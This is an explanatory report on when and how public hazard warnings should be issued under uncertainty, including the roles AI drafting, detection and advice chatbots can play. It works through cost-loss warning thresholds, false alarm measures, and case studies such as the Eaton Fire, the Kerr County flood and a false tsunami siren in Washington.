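# How AI systems should issue urgent public safety warnings when the facts are uncertain

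## How a public warning is made and where AI takes part

A public warning tells people in a particular place about a danger that is close or already there, usually with an instruction such as to leave or to stay indoors. Only an alerting authority, such as a county emergency office or a national weather service, may send an official warning. Its staff rarely have all the facts when they have to decide whether to send one. Sending it immediately may cause a false alarm, but the danger may arrive while they are still checking.

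Emergency managers now ask chatbots to write alerts, AI software scans sensor data and social media for signs of trouble, and frightened people ask chatbots whether to leave home. What an AI system should do while the facts are unclear depends a good deal on which of these jobs it is doing.

### From detection to response

*Obstacles to timely emergency messaging for acute incidents* (Bernfeld, 2020) follows the disaster researchers Mileti and Sorensen in dividing a warning system into detection, management and response. In the detection stage, scientists, police and firefighters use their own observations and instruments to notice a hazard and predict where it will go. In the management stage, emergency managers assess the threat, decide whether it justifies a message, write the message and transmit it. Response is what the public then does. Sometimes the management stage is skipped, as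 when the US National Weather Service sends its critical weather warnings automatically through a federal platform that feeds phones, televisions and radios.

Los Angeles County's published timeline of the January 2025 Eaton Fire shows how officials issued warnings as the fire developed. The fire broke out in the foothills north-east of Los Angeles on the evening of 7 January and at first spread east. Wind grounded the last aircraft at 6:45 p.m., and the commanders lost much of their view of the fire. The county's emergency office sent a first advisory on their instructions at about 6:48 p.m. By 10:30 p.m., evacuation orders and warnings covered more than thirty zones, but not the part of Altadena west of Lake Avenue.

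The early evidence about west Altadena was poor. Callers to 911 reported fire there from 10:50 p.m., but none of the locations they gave appears in the state's later records of damaged buildings. Some callers may have been mistaken or seen burning brush that never spread to a house. Field staff remember urging the command post, shortly before midnight, to evacuate the foothills as far as La Cañada, but the command staff do not remember this. A May 2026 amendment to McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) dates that request to 11:23 p.m. and adds two text messages sent minutes later, which named only two zones, both already under evacuation orders. The earliest building fire that inspectors could confirm west of Lake Avenue was at 12:55 a.m.

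At 2:18 a.m. firefighters radioed that they could see the fire front moving west. Commanders began to consider evacuating more areas, and at about 3:00 they told the emergency office to send an alert, which went out at 3:25. Satellite images indicate that the main front crossed Lake Avenue some time after 5:00, though spot fires had reached west Altadena before that.

Counting from the radio call, assessment and decision took about 42 minutes, and drafting and delivery took another 25. Those 25 minutes were normal for the county. *Five lessons from the Los Angeles wildfire report on emergency alerts*, in International Fire and Safety Journal, says reviewers found that issuing an evacuation order took 20 to 30 minutes, in an office that was short of staff and had little training on its new alerting software. The longest delay came before the radio call. The alert went out at 3:25, two and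 a half hours after the first confirmed burning building, and a tool that wrote the message instantly would have moved it only to perhaps 3:00. FireRescue1's *Report criticizes L.A. County wildfire response* notes that all 17 deaths confirmed by late January were in parts of west Altadena that received their orders many hours after the fire began. The death count does not show how many people an earlier alert would have saved.

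Other offices lose time to more ordinary problems. Bernfeld interviewed 15 American emergency managers in early 2019 about what delays or stops a warning. Their answers included confirming the threat, getting approval from superiors, fitting the text into a character limit, being locked out of the software and having to wake up at night. Bernfeld found most of the interviewees through personal contacts, so the list shows what can go wrong but not how often each problem occurs.

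Warnings can also fail to reach people because many counties run alert systems that residents must sign up for. Bernfeld cites a federal audit of four jurisdictions in which 9 to 17 percent of the population had signed up. During California's Tubbs Fire in 2017 and Camp Fire in 2018, officials used such systems and did not send a Wireless Emergency Alert, the US message that reaches every compatible phone in an area without sign-up.

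Then people have to act, and they seldom do so at once. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) describes a delay between receiving an alert and taking protective action as almost universal. People look for confirmation first, and what they find may be out of date. In Altadena that night, the phrase "The fire is moving east" spread on social media. It had been true in the evening, but Los Angeles County concluded that it made residents west of Lake Avenue slower to leave. The lead time of a warning, the time between the warning and the arrival of the danger, has to be long enough for this delay as well as the drive out.

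### The format an alert travels in

A warning travels from the sender's computer to the public's phones and sirens as structured data. The usual format is the *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), or CAP, published by the international standards body OASIS. An authority can write one CAP message and have every connected system convert it into the form it needs, such as a television caption, a synthesized voice on the radio or the right siren signal.

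The outer part of a CAP message gives the sender, the time and the status, which separates real alerts from exercises, tests and drafts. It also marks the message as a new alert, an update or a cancellation. The inner part contains one or more blocks of information about the event, including the affected area and text for people to read. Each block must carry three codes.

| Field | What it describes | Permitted values |
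|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Time available to act | Immediate (act now); Expected (act soon, within the next hour); Future (act in the near future); Past (no further action needed); Unknown |
| Severity | Intensity of the impact | Extreme (extraordinary threat to life or property); Severe (significant threat); Moderate (possible threat); Minor (minimal or no known threat); Unknown |
| Certainty | Confidence in the observation or forecast | Observed (has happened or is under way); Likely (probability above about 50%); Possible (about 50% or below); Unlikely (probability near zero); Unknown |

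Because the fields are separate, a sender can acknowledge that an event is uncertain without understating how severe it would be. If engineers think a dam might fail tonight but probably will not, the sender should code severity as Extreme and certainty as Possible. A person or machine with no basis for estimating the probability can code certainty as Unknown.

The certainty scale is coarse. A 5 percent chance of a dam failure and a 45 percent chance both count as Possible, although most people would want to respond to them differently. The severity scale also partly reflects likelihood, because OASIS defines Moderate as a "possible" threat. The codes don't determine whether to send a warning. That depends on the warning threshold, the probability of danger above which warning has a lower expected loss than staying silent.

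The codes help machines sort and route a message, but people read the text, which must be short. A Wireless Emergency Alert has a 90-character version and a longer one of at most 360 characters. *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, by Snair, Miller and Erwin, shows how badly an expert can use that space. Its sample alert, for a simulated county in Missouri, concerns an ammonia leak after a train derailment. It tells residents of an "ERZ" that they "must initiate SIP protocols immediately", which means that they should shelter indoors. At about 370 characters, it is also over the limit. Snair and colleagues are developing an AI drafting tool, so they have an interest in the comparison with expert drafts, but the fault they describe is real, and language models are good at rewriting jargon in plain words.

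### Counting right and wrong warnings

An authority deciding whether to warn the public can be wrong in two ways. Thomas Cova, a geographer at the University of Utah quoted by Medical Xpress (2016), describes these as issuing a warning when no hazard occurs and carrying on as normal when one does. Forecasters call the first a false alarm and the second a miss. A warning is also a false alarm if the danger occurs outside the place or time it covered, and a danger is also a miss if the warning comes too late to act on.

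Some invented numbers help show how the usual measures differ. Suppose a county looks back over 1,000 days when conditions were risky enough for someone to consider a warning.

| | Danger came | Danger did not come | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warned in time** | 16 | 24 (false alarms) | 40 |
| **Did not warn in time** | 4 (misses) | 956 | 960 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The probability of detection is the share of dangerous events that the county warned of in advance (16 out of 20, or 80 percent). The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that proved false (24 out of 40, or 60 percent). The false alarm rate is the share of occasions without a dangerous event on which the county sent a warning (24 out of 980, or about 2.4 percent).

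The last two names are so alike that people mix them up. A company selling this county's system could truthfully advertise a false alarm rate of 2.4 percent, even though most of the warnings were wrong. The rate also depends on whether the county counts days or hours. If it counted hours, the same 24 false alarms would be spread over roughly 24,000 quiet hours, and the rate would fall to 0.1 percent.

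The gap widens when the danger is rarer. If the detector still has an 80 percent probability of detection and a 2.4 percent false alarm rate, but the danger occurs on 2 days in 1,000 instead of 20, the county can expect 1.6 correct warnings and about 24 false ones, a false alarm ratio of roughly 94 percent. The same arithmetic applies to any automatic system that continuously monitors for rare events, however sophisticated it is.

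Real cases do not always fit the four boxes. The 3:25 a.m. alert in west Altadena was a success measured against the main fire front, which arrived more than an hour and a half later. But the alert came two and a half hours after the first confirmed house fire there, so it was a miss for anyone living next door to that house. Cova complains that a warning involves several choices at once. An authority can send the right instruction at the right time but to the wrong people, or reach the right people in time but tell them to do the wrong thing. A table that records only whether someone sent a warning would count both as successes.

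### Three roles for AI

*Harnessing Large Language Models for Disaster Management* (Lei, Dong and colleagues, 2025) surveys research on language models across every phase of a disaster. Each warning-related system it covers either drafts messages for an authority, detects hazards, or advises the public directly.

A drafting system works inside the management stage. After someone has decided to warn, the model turns the facts into a message, shortens it or translates it. Its typical errors are in the content, such as a wrong street or an instruction nobody gave, and a person who reads the draft may catch them. In practice, these systems tend to take on more tasks. Florida's BEACON network, launched in December 2024, automatically captures, prioritizes and translates emergency information for radio, television and a phone app, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida rolls out AI-driven emergency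 warning system* (2024). Software that ranks messages already influences what people hear about first.

Detection comes earlier in the chain. Lei and colleagues describe models that pick out disaster-related posts on social media, assess flood risk from historical records and descriptions of a place, and estimate the intensity of an earthquake. Automatic warning is older than these models. One scenario that guided the design of CAP is a beach with tsunami sirens wired to sensors. A siren sounds without human involvement once its own readings and those of other devices on the network together indicate an immediate threat. People disagree about whether an AI system with far messier inputs should also be allowed to issue warnings without a human.

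A system that read the 911 calls could have raised the alarm about west Altadena at 10:50 p.m., four and a half hours before the alert went out, and might have led to an earlier warning. But the reports in those calls did not match the damage records, and commanders believed at the time that the fire was not moving toward west Altadena. Such a system shortens the assessment only if somebody is willing to act on evidence of that quality.

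Chatbots that advise the public come in at the end of the process, when people have received a warning or wonder why they haven't. California's fire agency, Cal Fire, has put a chatbot on its website, and CalMatters reporters tested it for an article that LAist republished, *Cal Fire rolled out an AI chatbot*. They found that the bot could not give information about evacuation orders. It described one fire as 50 percent contained, based on a six-day-old update, when the true figure was 85 percent. It listed supplies for an "evacuation kit" but not for a "go bag". The bot was a fairly simple product from a company that sells chatbots to local governments, and it may be a poor guide to what the strongest current models can do, but old data is a problem for any model.

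Cal Fire's suggested remedy carries its own risk. An agency spokesman told the reporters that when a fire has no evacuation orders, the bot should say there do not appear to be any. That reply is helpful if the data is live, but with data even an hour old, at 3:30 on a morning like the one in Altadena, it would have been false reassurance, which means telling someone or implying that there is no danger when there is. An alerting authority can stay silent for a while when it is unsure, but a chatbot has to give some answer to the person who asked, and a reassuring answer can do the same harm as failing to warn them.

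### How far AI drafting has spread

In October 2026, Hurricane Isaias came ashore on the US Gulf Coast as a Category 3 storm. A county emergency manager in Alabama used an AI chatbot to make a graphic of where the storm might bring a "sting jet", a narrow stream of very strong wind, to the state's coast, and published it even though it was inaccurate. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) cites Laura Myers, director of the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety, who heard about the graphic from a meteorologist. Myers said the manager wanted local people to focus on the risk in their county, and the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do, but it was not meteorologically accurate".

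In that case, the manager wanted help drafting something that would get attention, but the picture that came back included a forecast of where the wind would blow. Forecasting belongs to the detection stage of the warning chain, and nobody trained to judge the forecast seems to have checked it before the public saw it.

It is hard to say how common this is. Bittle reports that most emergency management agencies forbid their staff to use generative AI, yet Myers and most other experts believe its use is already pervasive in state and local offices. These experts talk to emergency managers all the time, but their belief is not a count, and the counts that exist look much lower. In *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, a study from the research organization RAND, Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026) found 1,179 AI products from 717 companies that could support emergency work, but judged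 that most state and local offices are still at the earliest stage of adopting any of them. Only 11 percent of state offices and 11 percent of local offices had an in-house AI resource.

The 11 percent comes from IAEM's *Emergency Management Organizational Structures, Staffing, and Capacity Study* (2025), a national survey of more than 1,700 emergency managers. Just under a quarter of local jurisdictions responded, and the answers are now well over a year old. Even a current and complete survey of this kind could miss what happened in Alabama, because it would record what an office has, and an emergency manager needs only a chatbot account to use AI. Few offices have probably adopted AI formally, but many of their staff use it anyway, without the checks that a formal purchase might bring.

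Formally purchasing an AI product would not guarantee much, either. Fewer than 1 percent of the products in the RAND study come with a company's claim to meet either of the two main standards for responsible AI governance, and 68 percent of the companies do not advertise 24-hour technical support. Most of the products also need a continuous internet connection, which a power outage can interrupt. On the night of the Eaton Fire, safety shutoffs and burning power lines left parts of Altadena and Pasadena without electricity.

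## How likely a danger must be before a warning is justified

An official with a few doubtful 911 calls, like those about west Altadena at 10:50 p.m., cannot order people out of their homes on every rumor or wait until the danger is certain. Warning becomes the better choice at some probability in between, which depends on how much harm a false alarm would do and how much a missed warning would do.

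### The warning threshold

Call the probability of the danger p. An authority that warns makes a mistake only if the danger does not come, which has a probability of 1 − p, so the expected cost of warning is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. An authority that stays silent makes a mistake only if the danger does come, so the expected cost of silence is p times the cost of a miss. As p rises, silence gets more expensive and warning gets cheaper. The two are equal at the warning threshold, p*:

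p* = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

*Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) gives the rule in this form for weather services. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) derives it from the same two expected losses to test whether language models act on the probabilities they state.

Here, the harm from a missed warning means only the harm beyond what would have happened with a timely warning, so it excludes the loss of a house that would have burned anyway.

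Suppose a needless evacuation costs 1 unit and a miss costs 20. The threshold is then 1/21, or about 4.8 percent.

| Probability of danger | Expected cost of warning | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 4.8% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 10.00 |

Meteorologists have used an older version of this rule for a century. In their cost-loss model, protecting against bad weather costs C whether or not it comes, and being caught unprotected costs L. If the probability of bad weather is p, going unprotected costs p times L on average, so it makes sense to protect whenever p is greater than C/L.

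The two formulas agree. A false alarm wastes C. A miss causes a loss of L but saves the C that would have been spent on protection, so the net loss from the mistake is L − C. Substituting these values into the first formula makes its denominator C + (L − C), which equals L, so the formula reduces to C/L. In the evacuation example, C is 1 and L is 21.

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the model to a 1922 paper by Ångström. Carter's *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies* (1972) credits Thompson and Brier (1955) with showing that comparing p with C/L minimizes expense over a long run of decisions.

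Weather-dependent businesses use figures similar to a 5 percent threshold, though it may seem overcautious. The cost-loss ratios that Richardson collected from earlier studies include 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for choosing how much fuel an aircraft carries, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads.

One hazard can also have several thresholds, because some responses are more burdensome than others. Taggart and Wilke imagine a town on a river. Above 3 meters, the water covers a low causeway and causes traffic jams. Residents consider a missed flood at this level about as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold for a yellow warning is 50 percent. Above 4 meters, the flood closes the primary school. A miss is then three times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold for an orange warning is 25 percent. At 6 meters, the flood cuts off a third of the town,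 a miss is four times as bad, and the threshold falls to 20 percent. A forecaster who gives a 22 percent chance of the worst flood should issue the highest warning, even though that flood will probably not happen.

### Why sound warnings are often false

If an authority warns when the chance of danger is exactly 4.8 percent, about 95 percent of those warnings will be false. Roulston and Smith illustrate this with Aesop's shepherd boy in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. A false alarm costs six villagers an hour's work at $10 an hour, or $60, while a wolf attack costs three sheep at $200 each, or $600. The boy should therefore have called for help whenever he thought there was at least a 10 percent chance of a wolf. Up to 90 percent of his calls could then have been false, but the villagers stopped responding after two or three false alarms.

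A false alarm ratio of 90 percent is the maximum, though, because some warnings go out when the danger is much more likely than the threshold requires. If half of an authority's warnings are for dangers with a 5 percent probability and half for dangers with a 45 percent probability, the average probability is 25 percent and the false alarm ratio will be about 75 percent. An auditor who expects the ratio to equal 100 percent minus the threshold will wrongly conclude that the forecasts are inaccurate.

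The imaginary county in the previous section had a false alarm ratio of 60 percent, but if anything it warned too seldom. With the costs used here, its 24 false alarms caused 24 units of loss, while its 16 timely warnings prevented 320. Its four misses caused another 80 units of loss, so the county should have been willing to accept almost 80 more false alarms to catch all four.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that between 2011 and 2015 the share of American tornado warnings that were false alarms fell from 73 to 70 percent, while the share of tornadoes covered by a warning fell from 75 to 58 percent and the average lead time fell from 15 minutes to 8. Harold Brooks of the National Severe Storms Laboratory told the newspaper that forecasters were no less skilled than before but were using "a higher threshold for warning".

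If each detected tornado had one correct warning, the 2011 figures imply about 203 false alarms and 25 misses per 100 tornadoes, and the 2015 figures about 135 false alarms and 42 misses. Forecasters therefore avoided about four false alarms for each additional miss. Judged by direct harm alone, that was a good trade only if a miss is less than four times as bad as a false alarm, which is hard to believe of a strong tornado. But the weakest tornadoes are the hardest to warn of and often hit only fields and forests, and forecasters hoped that people would take the remaining warnings more seriously.

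If the county's danger occurred a tenth as often, about 94 percent of its warnings would be false, and many dangers are far rarer than that. Suppose an event is present in 1 of every 10,000 checks, and a detector catches 95 percent of these events with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. In a million checks, it would catch 95 of the 100 real events and raise 9,999 false alarms, so only about 0.9 percent of its alarms would be correct.

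That is well below 4.8 percent, so with the losses given above, an alarm from this detector would not by itself justify an evacuation. It would only if a miss were more than about 105 times as bad as a false alarm. The alarm still raises the probability of danger to roughly 94 times what it was before, which can be enough to justify a smaller step. If phoning a duty officer carries a loss of a hundredth of a unit and could prevent a loss of 20, the call is justified once the probability of danger exceeds about 0.05 percent, and after the alarm it is well above that.

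The officer may see it differently, because a system that checks once a minute would phone about 15 times a day over the nearly two years it takes to make a million checks. Any estimate of the harm done by each call would have to include what else the officer could have been doing. AI systems that scan sensors or social media can also make far more than one check a minute.

### What late and missing warnings have cost

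Early on 4 July 2025, the Guadalupe River in central Texas flooded Kerr County. The National Weather Service had issued a flash flood warning for the area around the town of Hunt at 1:14 a.m., 106 minutes before the river reached flood stage, according to an estimate Scripps News quotes from a federal review. According to the review itself, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026), the river began rising rapidly at Hunt at around 3 a.m. and crested at more than 37 feet at 5:10. By September 2025, at least 135 people were known to have died across the region, 117 of them in Kerr County, including 37 children.

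According to NewsNation's *Text timeline raises questions around Texas flood response* (2026), the first 911 call about flooding in the county came at 2:52. At 3:57 someone called from Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp upstream of Hunt, to say cabins were filling with water. Evacuation alerts for Hunt and the highway past the camp went out at 4:40, almost three and a half hours after the weather service's warning.

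The forecasters do not seem to have set their threshold too high. The lowest level of flash flood warning does not go to mobile phones. The Inspector General's office found that the local forecast office, knowing how often its area floods, issued every flash flood warning at one of the two higher levels so that phones would receive it. The delay came after the warnings were issued. The Texas Tribune (2026) quotes a state legislative inquiry's finding that Kerr County officials "effectively" disregarded the state's alerts and were largely absent from duty. The Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026) concludes that the camp failed to evacuate in time despite ample opportunity.

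Moving sleeping children to higher ground in a storm is risky, but much less risky than leaving them beside a river in flood, so even a low probability of flooding was enough to justify moving them. The weather service issues a flash flood warning when flooding is under way, imminent or highly likely, so anyone who believed the 1:14 warning already had a probability far above that threshold.

The August 2023 wildfire in Lahaina, on Maui, killed at least 102 people and destroyed more than 2,000 buildings, according to Maui Now's *Fire Safety Research Institute report*. Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2024) reports from the same inquiry that about 87 percent of people said they had received no text from the county about the high winds, and that only two of the five sirens along that coast worked. Officials sounded none of them. They said they feared residents would not realize the sirens meant a wildfire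 and might move deeper into danger, Hagerty reports in *Inside the Unregulated, Patchwork World of Emergency Alerts*.

Fear of warning too many people also kept officials in Paradise, California, from sending a Wireless Emergency Alert during the Camp Fire, which killed more than 80 people. Hagerty reports that they worried about reaching people who did not need to leave right away, because too many had left at once in an earlier fire. Less than 40 percent of residents had signed up for the town's own phone alerts, and less than a third received a warning on their cellphones. Colette Curtis, who works for the town, said its thinking is much different now.

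The death toll of a disaster overstates the harm from a missed warning, because some people would have died even with a good warning. The Hawaii Governor's Office attributes the Lahaina disaster to weather, old infrastructure, poor preparation and the way agencies managed the incident. If a timely warning could have prevented only half the harm that planners assumed, the harm from a miss in the earlier example would be 10 units instead of 20, and the threshold would rise from 4.8 to about 9 percent. A fire already burning at the edge of a dry town in a high wind would probably still exceed that threshold.

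### What a false alarm costs directly

The earlier evacuation of Paradise caused stress and traffic jams. The traffic is more dangerous because people who leave unnecessarily can block the road for those who need to get out, so a false alarm in one neighborhood may add to the harm in the next. A warning can also close schools, shops and bridges. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) weighs traffic disruption against lost lives and rebuilding. It finds that the best policy is to act while the risk of failure is still fairly low, because a collapse is usually far worse than a closure.

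Evacuations can also kill people. In September 2005, as Hurricane Rita headed for Texas, a bus evacuating nursing-home residents from the Houston area caught fire near Dallas, and 23 people died. The storm came ashore near the Louisiana border, well east of Houston.

The figures in this rough example are invented. Suppose a county evacuates 10,000 people for a day and each loses $200 in wages, fuel and lodging, for a total of $2 million. Suppose also that a miss would kill four people who could have escaped, and that the county values preventing a death at $10 million. The miss would then cost $40 million, so the ratio of the evacuation's cost to the miss's cost is 1 to 20, as used above.

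Evacuation also carries its own risks. If each evacuee has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in a crash or from the strain, moving 10,000 people causes an expected 0.1 deaths. Valued at $1 million, that raises the threshold from 4.8 to about 7 percent. Frail people face a much greater risk from being moved. If evacuating a hospital ward costs five times as much per patient as evacuating a healthy household, but the ward is in the same danger, C/L rises from 1/21 to 5/21 and the threshold for moving the ward is about 24 percent. If the probability of danger is 10 percent, it might be sensible to tell the ward to prepare to evacuate.

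A night of fear matters, especially to people who have lived through a disaster before, but officials may be tempted to leave distress out because it is harder to price and they don't have to pay for it. If avoiding that distress were worth another $100 to each of the 10,000 evacuees, it would add $1 million to the cost of a false alarm, as much as the risk of death did.

### Objections to reasoning from expected costs

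Many people object to putting deaths and lost wages on one scale, and Richardson lists the need to express consequences as numbers among the apparent weaknesses of the cost-loss model. But any probability threshold for warnings implies a ratio between the harm of a false alarm and the harm of a miss, even if nobody states it. In the early 2000s, the UK's severe weather service issued its "early warnings" at a probability of 60 percent. Under the model's formula, that threshold implies that a false alarm is one and a half times as bad as a miss, which few people would defend for severe weather. Roulston and Smith suggest a possible justification, that people might respond less to warnings if more of them were false. Working out the ratio made it possible to debate whether that reason is good enough.

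Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016) argue in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* that a warning agency is on "shaky ground" if it cannot quantify the losses and let outsiders examine them.

The ratio often does not have to be exact. If one group of residents thinks a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and another thinks it is 100 times as bad, their thresholds are 4.8 percent and 1 percent. Both groups should want a warning when the danger is 10 percent likely and no warning when it is 0.5 percent likely. They disagree only when the probability is between 1 and 4.8 percent, and the formula cannot settle which group is right. Someone with the authority to choose has to do so, preferably before the emergency.

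The model also assumes that only the long-run average matters. That may suit an airline that makes the same decision every day, but decades of savings on evacuations do not compensate a town that burns down. Carter describes a more cautious "mini-max" strategy, which calls for protective action more often, for people who cannot afford a bad run of losses. He tried several strategies on five-hour forecasts of cloud ceiling at Seattle's airport in the winter of 1965–66. The rule that minimizes long-run expense cost 10.3 percent of the losses at stake and the cautious strategy cost 11.2 percent, so caution added little expense in that case. Aversion to catastrophe is a reason to lower the threshold for a warning, and it does not justify an authority staying silent because it is not yet sure.

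A more technical objection is that the rule works only if the predicted probabilities match how often the events happen. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) states that the best threshold equals the cost-loss ratio if the forecast is perfectly calibrated. The study estimated the forecast's value over a range of thresholds and cost-loss ratios rather than using that threshold as an operating rule.

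Poor calibration can lead the authority to make the wrong decision. With the costs in the table, if a system estimates a true 10 percent danger at 1 percent, the authority will stay silent, at an expected cost of 2.00, when warning would have had an expected cost of 0.90. If the system estimates a true 1 percent danger at 10 percent, the authority will warn, at an expected cost of 0.99, when staying silent would have had an expected cost of 0.20.

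Richardson proposes relabeling the probabilities using past results. If events given a 30 percent chance have happened 10 percent of the time, the next 30 percent forecast would be treated as 10 percent. Economou and colleagues tried something similar on rainfall forecasts for the English county of Devon. A weather model produced 51 slightly different predictions for each period, and the share showing very heavy rain overstated how often such rain fell. The researchers fitted a correction to one winter's data and applied it to the next winter. Warnings based on the corrected probabilities led to lower total losses for a typical member of the public than those based on the raw ones.

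That correction was based on 324 periods, including roughly 16 with very heavy rain. No such record exists for the failure of a particular dam, or for many of the situations in which someone might ask a chatbot whether to flee. In those cases, the best anyone can do is give a range of probabilities. The decision is clear if the whole range is above the threshold, but another check may be worthwhile if the threshold falls inside the range.

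Low compliance doesn't change how likely a danger must be to justify a warning, though some officials doubt that a warning is worth sending if most people will ignore it. It reduces the warning's benefit and its burden by the same proportion. Suppose a share q of the public obeys. The expected loss with a warning is q × C for those who protect themselves plus (1 − q) × p × L for those who don't, while the expected loss without one is p × L. Warning is better when q × C is less than q × p × L. Because q cancels out, the threshold is still C/L, as Roulston and Smith point out.

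Roulston and Smith assume here that q, the share of people who obey a warning, stays fixed. If false alarms reduce it, the threshold should be higher. Also, q cancels out only if people who ignore a warning avoid its costs, and they don't always, because a closed road delays everyone. If the warning has a fixed cost of half a unit in addition to what each person spends on protection, the threshold is about 7 percent when everyone obeys and about 14 percent when only a quarter do.

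The case is different if people obey an instruction that is wrong for them. An order to drive down a road that is about to burn could do more harm than silence, and no probability of fire would justify it. The Lahaina officials had a worry of this kind about their sirens, but it applied only to that type of signal and was not a reason to withhold a phone message containing the word "fire".

How likely a danger must be to justify a warning depends on whose losses are counted. Economou and colleagues drew up hypothetical losses for a member of the public and for a forecaster who worries about looking foolish. A red warning followed by hardly any rain counted as a loss of 25 points for the member of the public and 70 for the forecaster. With the same rainfall probabilities, the best rule for the public included red warnings, while the best rule for the forecaster never issued one. The Met Office's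 own automated guidance was much closer to the forecaster's rule, issuing a single red warning in the whole winter. A company that sells an AI warning system has its own potential losses, such as bad publicity and lawsuits, and a threshold chosen to limit those may not suit the people it warns.

Counting only the public's losses does not entirely solve the problem, because some people lose more than others. A false alarm may cost an hourly worker a day's pay and a salaried worker nothing. And if enough people each lose a little, the sum of their losses can outweigh a life, which seems to many people the wrong way to decide.

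The total is not always necessary. Where everyone in an area faces about the same danger and the same inconvenience, each person can weigh one against the other and reach the same answer, so nobody's interests are sacrificed for anyone else's. Where people differ, the authority can sometimes give them different instructions, as with the hospital ward, or warn a smaller area. Richardson advises each user to act when the probability exceeds their own cost-loss ratio. Economou and colleagues suggest an online service in which people enter their own losses once and then receive warnings based on them.

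A siren can't adjust its warning to each person's circumstances, because everyone in earshot hears the same sound. A chatbot talking to one person comes much closer to doing so, because it can ask whether they have a car, small children or a parent who can't be moved safely.

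## When another check is worth the delay

An authority that is unsure whether to issue a warning can spend a few minutes finding out more before deciding, by phoning someone who lives beside the river, looking at a traffic camera or waiting for the next satellite image. A check can prevent a false alarm, but it delays the warning if the danger is real.

### The cost of waiting

Suppose an authority plans to make one check and then warn only if the check points to danger. The check's sensitivity, s1, is the probability that it detects a danger that is real. Its specificity, s0, is the probability that it gives the all-clear when there is no danger. D is the extra loss from sending a correct warning after the check instead of immediately. Checking first is better than warning now when

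(1 − p) × s0 × cost of a false alarm > p × [s1 × D + (1 − s1) × cost of a miss]

The left side is what the authority gains by checking. There is no danger with probability 1 − p, the check shows this with probability s0, and the authority then avoids a false alarm. The right side is what the authority loses by checking. With probability p the danger is real. The check usually detects it, and the warning goes out late, at a loss of D. If the check doesn't detect it, no warning goes out, which is a miss.

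In this example, the chance of danger is 30 percent, the check has a sensitivity and specificity of 99 percent, and the losses are, as before, 1 for a false alarm and 20 for a miss.

| | Loss from warning late (D) | Gain from checking | Loss from checking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsunami from across the ocean | Near 0 | 0.69 | 0.06 | Check first |
| Flash flood just upstream | 10 | 0.69 | 3.03 | Warn now |

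The probability of danger and the quality of the check are the same in both rows, so the difference comes entirely from D. The two sides are equal when D is about 2.1. With these numbers, a check is worth making only if the delay would lose less than about a tenth of what a timely warning could save.

Delay does little harm until it cuts into the time people need to evacuate. If a wave is 200 minutes away and a town needs 90 minutes to empty, the authority has 110 minutes to spare, so a 20-minute check does almost no harm. If the wave is 100 minutes away, the same check leaves only 80 minutes for the evacuation, which is too little time for the last people in line to get out.

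A weak check can be useless even when there is plenty of time. If its sensitivity is only 80 percent, the loss from relying on it in the tsunami case rises from 0.06 to 1.2, which is more than the gain. After an all-clear from such a check, the probability of danger would still be about 8 percent, above the warning threshold of 4.8 percent. The authority should warn whatever the result, so it may as well warn immediately. An all-clear from the check with 99 percent sensitivity lowers the probability to about 0.4 percent, which is low enough to justify standing down.

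Below the warning threshold, a system that doesn't check will stay silent, and checking compares well with silence. If the chance of the flash flood is only 1 percent, checking first reduces the expected loss from 0.20 to about 0.11, because a late warning is still better than none.

### The Washington sirens

At 7:08 p.m. Pacific time on 29 November 2026, an earthquake struck under the sea near the western end of Alaska's Aleutian Islands. Six minutes later, the National Tsunami Warning Center, in *Public Tsunami Message Number 1* (2026), put the magnitude at 7.5 and issued a tsunami warning for the Aleutians. For the other Pacific coasts of the United States and Canada, it said that "the level of tsunami danger is being evaluated".

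The message reached the alert center of Washington State's Emergency Management Division, and staff set off the tsunami sirens along the state's coast. A spokesperson, Karina Shagren, said in an email that well-meaning staff had "activated the sirens before fully understanding the warning" (OPB, *Washington Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren*, 2026).

At 7:43, 29 minutes after the warning center's first message, *Public Tsunami Message Number 2* (2026) ruled out any threat to Washington and revised the earthquake's magnitude to 7.4. At 8:15, *Public Tsunami Message Number 3* (2026) lowered the Aleutian warning to an advisory. The center had recorded no destructive tsunami when it canceled the advisory at 9:00 in *Public Tsunami Message Number 4* (2026).

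By then many people had fled. Traffic stopped in Ocean Shores, a town of about 8,000. One resident said friends had told her of people driving the wrong way and fighting over places on the road, according to KIRO 7's *False tsunami alarm causes panic for WA coastal communities* (2026). A city council member in Ilwaco told reporters of gridlock and minor collisions. Grays Harbor County's emergency call center received more than 900 calls, according to KIRO 7's *Grays Harbor County says tsunami sirens sounded in error after Alaska earthquake* (2026). In Focal News's *Washington Emergency Management Apologizes for False Tsunami Sirens* (2026), a county official said her office learned about the sirens when the public did.

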